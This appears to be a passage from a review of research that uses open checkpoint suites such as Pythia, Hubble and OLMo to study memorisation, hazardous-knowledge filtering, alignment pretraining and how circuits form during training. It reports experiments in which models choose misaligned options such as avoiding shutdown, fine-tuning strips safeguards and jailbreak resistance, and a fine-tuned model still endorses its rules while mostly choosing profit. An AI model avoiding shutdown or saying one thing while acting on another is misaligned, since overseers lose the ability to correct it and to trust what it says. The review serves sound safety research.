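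The team scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints from the first pass through the deduplicated data, at every model size from 70M to 12B. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the team had to treat all sequences between two checkpoints as if the model had trained on them at the same moment.

Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, while the 70M model showed no lasting memorisation. It also depended on when a batch appeared in training, in a pattern that seems to follow the learning rate. When the rate was high, the model memorised each batch strongly at first, but later updates soon erased the effect. Towards the end of training, the initial effect was weaker but more of it lasted, so the final model had memorised the latest batches best. These patterns were similar across model sizes,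 so small models may help forecast memorisation in larger ones. Contrary to the Pythia paper, Lesci and colleagues conclude that developers who must use text they do not want a model to memorise should put it early in training.

They attribute the disagreement to the different measures and statistics, which is plausible. An exact match of 32 tokens is a strict criterion, and a small average gain for late text would make few more passages meet it. Some of the passages that do meet it may be easy to predict, such as standard legal wording, and a model can complete these wherever they appeared in training. Still, both studies were limited to text already in the Pile. An experimenter who chooses the text and its position in training can test the question more directly.

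### Planting and removing text

Pythia's two versions, with and without near-duplicates, are a simple experiment on removing text. Contrary to several earlier papers, Biderman and colleagues found that deduplication had no clear benefit for performance. However, a difference between the two versions would have been hard to trace to a single cause, because deduplication changed the mix of sources as well as the amount of repetition, and also led to the partial second pass through the data.

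Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built the *Hubble* suite for controlled experiments on memorisation. Its eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1B and 8B), two amounts of training text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that text. The standard version is English web text, and the "perturbed" version adds passages from books, invented biographies, chats and benchmark questions, among other material that developers might not want a model to memorise.

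The team randomly assigned each planted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In ordinary data, frequently repeated texts tend to differ from rare ones. They may be simpler, for instance, which makes it hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple. Random assignment removes this link, and the texts assigned zero copies provide a fair comparison group. The team also removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the planted texts, to keep the copy counts accurate. The planted material totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and did not measurably harm the models' general abilities.

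With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and recommend it as a way to reduce the risk from sensitive data. The 8B models memorised more than the 1B models from the same number of copies. After only 16 copies of a planted biography, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail with nearly perfect accuracy if an attacker already had most of the text. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker had only the person's name. A single copy of a benchmark question raised scores on three of the benchmarks, but mostly did not help with other questions from the same test.

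To address the disagreement about data order, the team trained six more 1B models with the texts planted in only one half or one quarter of training. The model that received them in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end, while the model that received them in the last quarter had memorised more than one that received them throughout. This supports Lesci and colleagues. Fitting all the copies into a quarter of the run made them four times as concentrated as usual, which may have inflated the result for late text. The result for early text is more convincing because the model forgot even concentrated repetition. The timing experiments cover only one model size and one amount of text, so it is less certain how well early placement reduces memorisation in an 8B model.

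Hubble is efficient because each perturbed run contains thousands of small experiments. This is valid only if the planted texts do not affect one another, so Wei and colleagues trained three more 1B models, each with only one category of planted text (copyright, privacy or test questions). Each matched the fully perturbed model on its own category. Experiments on broader traits cannot share a run like this, because the intervention may affect everything the model does. A researcher testing whether some kind of text makes a model more deceptive needs a separate run for each version of the text.

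### Repeating runs with new seeds

Two models trained on the same text with different random seeds will differ. If researchers train only one model for each condition, they cannot tell whether changing the data made more difference than changing the seed would have.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured this variation by adding 45 training runs to Pythia. They covered five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M) and trained nine new seeds of each, which makes ten with the existing run. Every new run has the full set of 154 checkpoints, or about 7,000 altogether. A new seed changed more than the starting weights and the data order. Because the training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, the sequences themselves also differ from run to run.

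At each size, the ten runs improved at about the same points in training and finished with similar accuracy, except for two of the 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. A researcher who trained a single 410M model would have had a one in five chance of getting one of these runs. If that model had been trained on altered data, the researcher might well have blamed the data for the instability.

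Individual answers varied between runs much more than average scores did. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. Two models with the same overall score can therefore disagree on many questions. This matters for safety research, which often concerns specific behaviours more than average accuracy, such as whether a model lies in a given situation.

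Scores for gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs, more than real differences between the models. This weakens the pronoun experiment only somewhat, because the retrained and original models shared a seed and at least 79% of their training. Much of the variation between seeds should therefore affect both equally. Whether the effect would be as large with another seed is unknown.

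Experiments that train models from scratch are less protected from chance variation, because adding or removing documents can also rearrange the batches. The largest PolyPythias models have only 410 million parameters, a limit that van der Wal and colleagues attribute to computing costs. They mention one larger effort, by Madaan and colleagues (2024), who trained ten 7B models with different seeds. The checkpoints from those runs are not public, so outsiders cannot use them to measure how much safety-related behaviour varies by chance in models of that size.

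### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Developers who release a model's weights cannot stop others from training it further, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo most safeguards added after pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned dangerous material, focusing on knowledge related to biological weapons.

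Researchers trained several 6.9B models with the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of more selective material. The baseline model trained on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which excluded 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the later one. For another version, they ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the later phase and restored those it classified as harmless. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

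The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous expertise. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, while guessing would score 25%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

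The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had resisted. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics, but the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the same training.

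Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. When the team supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The team also trained models on false biological information, but this did not help.

The keyword filter discarded a good deal of harmless biology along with the dangerous text, and this may have contributed to the models' resistance. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works as well for tendencies as for knowledge. A model cannot easily reconstruct specific technical facts that were missing from its training, but producing toxic language takes little expertise, and earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had mixed results. The experiments used one model size and no instruction tuning,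 so they do not show whether more capable models could work out the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

Pythia's existing weights were of little use for this question because none of the original runs had omitted the relevant text. The project instead reused Pythia's architecture and EleutherAI's training software. It then released its own models, and another group soon built on them.

### Text about AI and later alignment

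In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because their training text so often describes AI systems behaving badly. They compared four 6.9B models. The first, the baseline, started from the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI from the training data. They trained the third and fourth on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The third model's documents described AI systems choosing harmful actions in high-stakes situations, and the fourth's described them choosing good actions.

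The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two options, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The team wrote its synthetic documents around 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the other 1,503. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
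| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-back scenarios are the fairer test, because each of the others had thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations. On the held-back scenarios, adding good examples still made a very large difference, removing discussion of AI made a substantial one, and adding bad examples made none. The evidence that good examples help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that more bad examples do harm, although the effect of removing discussion of AI suggests that ordinary text about AI has some negative influence.

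Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, with data from OLMo 3. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. Surprisingly, the model pretrained with bad examples also did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer picture of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. Anyone who had tested only the finished models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the documents' effect during pretraining.

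Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and the team could not afford to repeat any with a new seed. The error bars show variation across eight wordings of the prompt, not between runs. Tice and colleagues cite PolyPythias, among other work, as evidence that training is fairly stable. But the largest PolyPythias model is a seventeenth of the size, and the paper found that individual answers vary a good deal between runs. The drop from 40% to 6% is very unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% is less certain. Training each of the four models with ten seeds would take about 800,000 processor hours.

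Because a full training run is expensive, developers would like to know whether they can add such text near the end. Tice and colleagues found that doing so gave most of the benefit. When they added good examples only in the last 1% of base training, the model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution, into about 10% of pretraining documents. One model received the reflections from the start, another only in the final stage, and others not at all. The controls were tighter than in most such studies. The early and late models learned from the same tokens, and the team kept filtered documents in their original batches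 but excluded them from the loss, so filtering did not change the data order.

The team ran the comparison with a 1.7B model trained on 100 billion tokens and a 3B model trained on 500 billion. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, starting early beat starting late by about 4 percentage points in the smaller setup and 19 in the larger. On a difficult test of whether models followed the constitution, the advantage grew from about 7 points to 14. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), starting late worked at least as well at both scales.

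A team that ran only the smaller setup might have concluded that timing hardly mattered for the dilemmas. However, the results do not show whether the larger model or the additional text caused the growth, because both changed together. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings come from a single configuration and seed. Related work does not always show the same trend. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), models trained on text with added safety reflections resisted attacks and recognised unsafe content better than models with only safety post-training at each of four sizes from 135M to 4B. However, the models with only post-training improved rapidly at recognising unsafe content as size increased, and the paper suggests that in larger models, adding reflections only to later text may keep much of the benefit.

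These findings may be compatible, since the two studies added different material. Tice and colleagues added documents about AI systems, while Minder and colleagues added comments in the voice of the future assistant, whose benefit depended on post-training in a matching style. The advantage of starting early is also consistent with Hubble's finding that models forget early text. In both alignment studies, the models that started early kept receiving the added material throughout pretraining, while Hubble's first-quarter model received none after the first quarter.

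The effects also have to last through later training. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples. The models that had received reflections from the start still scored higher on values, although every model got worse. All of them also became much less resistant to jailbreaks, with direct attacks succeeding about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and between 20% and 60% of the time after it. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples largely prevented the damage.

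Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small amount of fine-tuning data could undo an intervention made late in base training. They started from finished open-weight models of up to 110 billion parameters, so they did not need a suite, though they used OLMo 3's public data for part of the mid-training and for the instruction tuning. In their fictional setting, the model assigns ships to trade routes and can either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

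The method also generalised poorly to rules that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. Training on documents about the full charter raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27B model. Baines and colleagues did not try adding the documents from the start of pretraining, so earlier insertion might have held up better. They also caution that frontier companies may use more effective methods than the public ones they tested. Conversation would not have exposed the problem in their models, because after the 164 examples the largest model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, even though it now usually chose profit.

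## Following how abilities and mechanisms form during training

Researchers can use checkpoints to measure an ability, or the mechanism behind it, at many points in a training run and see when it appeared, what else changed at the same time, and whether it lasted. Changing the training text and comparing only the finished models can show that the text mattered, but not how the models changed during training.

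### The argument for studying training

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, made an early case for studying how models develop during training in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. She uses "creationism" for methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it developed. She compares some structures in finished models to the human tailbone, which had a use at an earlier stage and then lost it. A researcher who has seen only the final model may invent a purpose for such a structure.

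In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra described neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, the network's performance improved, even though such a selective response might suggest that the neurons are necessary. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues add that later work identified the neurons as a remnant of early training.

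Interpretability researchers often test what a component does by switching it off, which Saphra thinks can mislead them. If switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may handle French, or it may simply interact strongly with the rest of the network. Training history provides another check, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability. Saphra accepts that a finished model is enough to show that a neuron responds to some property, and that causal claims still require interventions. She recommends repeating any analysis of a final model on several earlier checkpoints, which takes little extra work if they already exist.

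Biderman and colleagues want a scientific theory of training, and they propose three abilities, each harder than the last, as signs of progress towards one:

- **Predict:** forecast a property of a model from its training setup, before the run ends and ideally before it starts.
- **Intervene:** notice that a run is heading towards something undesirable and redirect it while training continues.
- **Design:** choose the desired properties in advance and build a training procedure that reliably produces them.

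Developers can routinely predict a model's loss, but few of its other properties. As an example of an unsolved design problem, Biderman and colleagues describe a hypothetical image generator that should depict women in each profession at the rate reported in official statistics. Matching the share of women in the training images to that rate is not enough, and no current training method produces the desired result. They also caution that being able to predict or design a model's properties is a sign of understanding but doesn't prove it, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything.

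Some safety researchers would object that deployed systems need protection now and that post-training can supply it. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, but they blame recurring failures such as jailbreaks on the habit of relying on them. These failures are real, but they don't prove that a science of training would do better. The strongest evidence that it would is still narrow. For example, data filtering by O'Brien and colleagues made one kind of knowledge hard to restore.

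### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism that researchers have followed through training is the induction head, an attention head that copies whatever followed the current token earlier in a passage. Attention heads are the parts of an attention layer that move information from earlier tokens to the current one.

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token just before it. The induction head attends to a position marked with the current token and raises the probability of the token at that position. Researchers test for this behaviour with a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that the model can't rely on memorised phrases.

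*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models through training at Anthropic. It measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. Before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, this gap was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

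Induction heads formed in the same window, and the improvement was large enough to leave a small bump in the overall loss curve. Over that window, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, where the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The team also had evidence that the heads cause the improvement. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in sequence, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. The team altered the architecture so that each attention head could blend the previous token into the information it searches, which is what the first of the two heads normally does. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the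 induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues ran no removal experiments on their full-scale models, and they had only 15 checkpoints for each, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. They also suggest that both changes might follow from a third, such as the model learning to combine its layers. The large models were private, so outsiders couldn't add checkpoints or run the missing experiments.

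The transition may also be more gradual inside the model than it looks from outside. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. Components can also lose a role during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small transformers to near-perfect accuracy on a copying task. At the end of training, cutting the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Making the same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that these heads had once contributed directly to the output, which testing only the final model would have missed.

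### Circuits across Pythia's sizes and checkpoints

Pythia allowed researchers outside the large laboratories to ask the same questions about whole circuits. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied four simple tasks. One was the indirect-object task, in which the model must complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". The others were choosing a pronoun that fits a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year.

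They measured performance on models from 70M to 12B parameters but searched for circuits only in those up to 2.8B, because searching the two largest would have taken too much compute. At each checkpoint, they used an algorithm to estimate how important each connection between components was. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when the activity in all the others was replaced with activity from a different sentence.

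Attention heads of the same type formed at similar points in training across model sizes. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output in the indirect-object task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before the model could do the task or at the same time. Surprisingly, beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. Models from 410M to 2.8B learned the indirect-object task fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it about as slowly as the 160M model.

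The method for solving that task also stayed the same. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to turn attention away from it, and the name movers copy the name that remains. Tigges and colleagues scored each step by how much of the relevant effect disappeared when they disabled the heads they had assigned to it. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and were stable across checkpoints in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters.

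The heads that carried out the steps did change. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance held steady. Larger models tended to keep the same components for longer. They also used larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. The 160M circuit had no heads specialised in detecting duplicate tokens, although larger ones did. Heads that suppress repeated words helped Pythia with the task, whereas in GPT-2 small they had made performance worse.

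So a safety monitoring tool tied to one specific attention head could fail after further training, even if the model still solved the task in the same way. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays constant, and that individual neurons are usually too low.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this consistency. The tasks were easy enough for small models, and harder tasks may allow several solutions. The team scored the models against a method it had worked out from the end of training, so the scores might have missed changes in whatever that method doesn't explain. Finally, all the Pythia models learned from the same text in the same order. This makes comparisons between sizes fair, but Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that it may also be why the models learned the tasks at the same time. Agreement among the sizes is therefore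 weaker evidence than agreement among independently designed models.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares Pythia with other families, including GPT-2-sized models that another group trained on different text with several random seeds. Early in training, a model's predictions mostly follow how common each word is, then how common pairs of words are, and then triples. This order holds across the families, but it describes only the models' outputs, so their internal circuits could still differ.

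### When word frequency starts to matter

In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues asked when in training a model starts to do better on questions whose terms are common in its training text. For each checkpoint of the deduplicated models, they counted how often each number from 0 to 99 had occurred in the text the model had seen so far. They compared this count with the model's average accuracy on 50 questions containing that number, such as "What is 24 times 37?". They did the same for trivia questions, counting how often the people, places and things in a question and its answer had appeared together.

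For the first 65,000 steps (45% of training), accuracy did not correlate with how often a task's terms appeared in the training data. After that, models with 2.8 billion or more parameters began to do better on frequent terms, while smaller models largely did not. On multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most frequent tenth of the numbers and the least frequent tenth widened as training went on.

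It is less clear what changed at step 65,000. Models under 1 billion parameters rarely answered correctly even with 16 worked examples in the prompt, and a model that gets almost everything wrong can't do better on frequent terms. Step 65,000 may therefore be when the larger models became able to do the tasks at all. The scoring may also have made the change look more sudden, because exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly, as Barez and colleagues point out. The correlation also doesn't show that frequency caused the higher accuracy, since some common numbers, such as 2 and 10, are easy to multiply. Randomly assigning how many times each text appears in the training data, as in the Hubble suite, better separates the effects of frequency and difficulty.

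The study needed several model sizes, checkpoints and the training text, but the exact order of the text probably mattered little. EleutherAI had shuffled the data, so a number common in the whole corpus was also common in nearly any large portion of it.

### Tracking features and the readout

Outputs can lag behind changes inside a model, so some researchers track its features. A crosscoder helps them do this by learning one list of features for several checkpoints at once. Separate sparse autoencoders trained on each checkpoint would each produce their own list, and the lists are hard to match. In a crosscoder, each feature has a separate direction at each checkpoint, and the length of that direction indicates how strongly the model uses the feature there. Researchers can then see a feature form, change or fade over training.

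*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied this method to Pythia checkpoints from about 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens into training. One feature shared by the two early checkpoints responded to the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", and its relative influence on the task fell from 0.53 to 0.33 to 0.15 across the three. Later features responded to broader groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. Features kept becoming more abstract after accuracy had levelled off, so a model's scores can stay the same while its internal organisation changes. The method worked less well when the checkpoints were far apart. More features went unused, and replacing the real activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by about 0.35, compared with less than 0.2 in most other cases.

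*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, by Ge and colleagues, fits a crosscoder to activity on 800 million tokens of text. The crosscoder determines whether a feature is active at each checkpoint, so a feature can appear partway through training or disappear. Barez and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that features for particular tokens and surface statistics form before abstract and semantic ones. This order agrees with the pattern in *Crosscoding Through Time*.

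He et al. adapted Ge et al.'s method to study the readout, which scores the possible next tokens. Their crosscoder works on the weights, so it needs no sample of text. Fitted to 32 checkpoints each from three Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B, it accounted for 81–92% of the variation in the readouts.

To find out what the readout was learning, the team trained simple classifiers to recognise 35 word categories, such as animal nouns, from the readout's weights in Pythia 160M. Median accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 87% by the end of training. The classifiers could recognise all 35 categories by step 1,000, and accuracy for 33 of them improved most between steps 128 and 1,000.

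The team also combined the internal state from one checkpoint with the readout from another. Given "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia 1B at step 1,000 assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are", but combining the same internal state with the final readout reverses the order. The final readout raised accuracy on such sentences from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when the team rotated that readout to line up with the earlier one, which makes this result less convincing. The result is firmer for ordinary text, where using the step-1,000 readout with internal states from step 256 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats, and an intermediate readout still did better than the model's own after alignment.

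He and colleagues then changed only the readout's learning rate in their 31M-parameter models. The typical readout feature was strongest at step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 at the normal rate, and step 32 at four times the normal rate. After 270 million tokens, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 nats below the normal one, but by the end of training the models' losses were within 0.06 nats of each other, so an early comparison would have overstated the benefit of a faster readout. The team trained only one model per setting. The effect could also be smaller in larger models, because the readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia 1B.

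### The local learning coefficient

The methods described so far require researchers to choose an ability or component to track, or to interpret a long list of features. The local learning coefficient is a single number that might help researchers notice a change they weren't looking for. It measures how many ways there are to adjust a model's weights slightly without making its predictions worse.

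Imagine all the small changes to the weights that raise the loss by less than some amount ε, and call the volume of that region V(ε). As ε gets smaller, the region shrinks according to

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where λ is the coefficient, c is a constant and m is a second geometric quantity that matters less. Take a model with one weight, w. If changing the weight raises the loss by w², the region for ε = 0.01 has a width of 0.2, and the region for ε = 0.0001 has a width of 0.02. If the loss rises by w⁴ instead, the width goes only from 0.63 to 0.2. The coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. A lower number means that the weights are less tightly constrained, so the model is in effect simpler than its parameter count suggests.

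Nobody can compute this volume for a language model, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. To sample, a program takes small random steps around the checkpoint's weights, with a penalty for moving too far from them. If many nearby settings work almost as well, the average loss stays close to the checkpoint's loss and the estimate is low.

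The theory behind the coefficient comes from Bayesian statistics. It predicts that the favoured solution is the one with the lowest value of n × loss + λ × log n, where n is the number of examples and λ is the coefficient. When n is small, a simple solution is favoured even if it is less accurate. As n grows, accuracy matters more, and at some point a more complex solution is favoured instead. This could explain why learning happens in stages, but language models don't learn by Bayesian inference, so the theory applies to them only by analogy.

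*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) tested the idea on a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. Plateaus in the coefficient divided the run into five stages. The model learned which words follow each other in the first stage and longer common phrases in the second. The heads that track previous tokens formed in the third stage and the induction heads in the fourth. The coefficient therefore picked out the formation of induction heads, the best-known transition in the field, without a test designed for it. Other seeds gave similar stages. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only where training has settled into a minimum, and a model in the middle of training has not, but Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates were stable.

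An earlier paper, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), also supports the reliability of the estimates. Ten training runs of a similar model with 3.3 million parameters ended with nearly the same estimate, which was a small fraction of the parameter count.

A refined version measures one attention head at a time. According to Barez and colleagues, it separated heads by function and revealed a previously unknown circuit for common groups of words that need not be adjacent. The method's developers have applied it only to toy models, and it takes a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues also describe the evidence that the coefficient detects transitions as mostly retrospective, because researchers matched changes in the coefficient to events they already knew about. Nobody has yet shown that it can predict a transition.

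### Comparing post-training stages

Pythia has only base models, so studies of how an assistant acquired its habits need a family like OLMo, which includes intermediate post-training versions. *Answering in the User's Variety* uses OLMo and other open families to study why assistants usually answer in Standard English even when the user writes in another variety. The researchers compared ten series of models, six of them OLMo, on 287 requests written in several varieties of English. They scored how closely the replies matched the user's variety, from 0 for no adjustment to 1 for replies that differed as much as the requests did.

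OLMo 2 7B's score for British spelling was 0.171 in the base model, 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.058 after preference training and 0.060 after reinforcement learning. The first two post-training steps caused the whole decline. The base model scored only 0.022 for African American English, and this fell to almost zero after fine-tuning. After preference training, the model could still produce African American English when users explicitly asked for it, using its features at 57% of the rate found in authentic text. The base model already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatised ones, so that ranking came from pretraining rather than post-training.

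Many open-weight releases allow a comparison of the base model with the finished assistant, which would have revealed the decline but not which training step caused it. The intermediate versions also let the team examine the effect of preference training more directly. They took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety of English and one in Standard English, and measured how much preference training changed the probability of each. After adjusting for how likely each reply had been beforehand, they found that preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten series. This result is less certain than the decline in the replies themselves, because OLMo 2 32B showed the opposite pattern without the adjustment, and the team's preregistered analysis gave a clear effect in only two series.

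The released data also made an experiment possible. Only 0.81% of the prompts in OLMo 2 7B's preference data triggered the team's dialect detectors. The team repeated preference training for OLMo 2 1B on part of Ai2's data, adding examples that rewarded replies in dialect. Adding 20,000 examples, or 14% of the total, had no detectable effect. With 60,000, or 33%, the model matched users' dialect more in all four runs, but it also began using dialect with people who had written in Standard English.

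### What can go wrong with training histories

Researchers sometimes treat a checkpoint as if it were a finished model trained on less text. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *EvoLM* by comparing models trained on exactly 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. They fine-tuned every model on the same 100,000 examples, then tested it on the two easiest levels of the MATH benchmark. The table shows accuracy on general tests before fine-tuning and the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

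| Tokens | Model | General tests | MATH level 1 | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | Finished run | 46.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 billion | Mid-run checkpoint | 46.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion | Finished run | 49.4% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| 40 billion | Mid-run checkpoint | 49.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

The main reason is the learning rate. While it is high, each batch changes the weights so much that the model keeps overshooting good settings. Lowering the rate near the end lets the weights settle, which has happened in a finished 40-billion-token run but not at a checkpoint a quarter of the way through a longer run. The gap between the two is small enough to be chance on general tests, but it is large in mathematics. The difference in mathematics would have been easy to miss without the fine-tuning, and a safety researcher who relied on mid-run checkpoints could similarly underestimate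 what a finished model can do.

This problem matters less when researchers follow a single run, or compare Pythia models at the same step, because those models are all at the same point in their learning-rate schedules. But the schedule can still produce changes that look like natural development. Pythia's learning rate stops rising at step 1,430, in the middle of the period when the readout changes most. To check for this, He and colleagues halved the warm-up period in one of their small models, and the typical readout feature still peaked at the same checkpoint.

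The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a change. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which corresponds to steps 1,192 to 2,384 in Pythia. Only one saved checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls in that range. Pythia can therefore be used to confirm roughly when the heads appear, but it is a poor test of how suddenly they appear. Even the denser early checkpoints have gaps. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), which follows Pythia 1.4B through 19 checkpoints, notes that there are none between steps 256 and 512.

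A lack of early checkpoints can also change what researchers find. In Pythia 1B, He and colleagues classified 24% of readout features as peaking early and then fading. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure was 0.02%. Researchers using a suite whose first checkpoint was at step 1,000 would have seen almost no sign of these features.

Most of these studies also follow only one run per model, and a single run is least reliable as a guide to early training. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that continued training from the same checkpoint several times with different random choices. Copies started from early checkpoints could end up with very different solutions, while those started from later ones tended to reach closely related solutions. In the repeated Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues, the general timetable was fairly consistent, but two of the ten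 410M runs went badly wrong.

Even if a circuit forms just before an ability appears in every run, it may not produce the ability, because both may depend on something else the model has learned. Switching off the circuit in a finished model shows whether the model needs it then, but not whether its formation gave rise to the ability. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the circuit's formation, as Olsson and colleagues did by changing the architecture. Barez and colleagues describe another case, in models that fill in missing words. Attention patterns that follow sentence structure formed shortly before the models improved at grammar, and when researchers suppressed those patterns during training, the improvement came later. No comparable experiment supports the timings that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia or the change at step 65,000.

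Prediction is an even harder test of internal measurements, and researchers have tried it on few of them. In nearly all the work that Barez and colleagues review, researchers studied a finished mechanism, devised a measure of it and then applied that measure to earlier checkpoints. They already knew the outcome, so they could choose a measure that fitted it. A suite would allow a stricter test, in which researchers choose a warning sign using the small models, then go through a larger model's checkpoints in order, recording each forecast before opening the next checkpoint.

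## Predicting larger models from smaller ones

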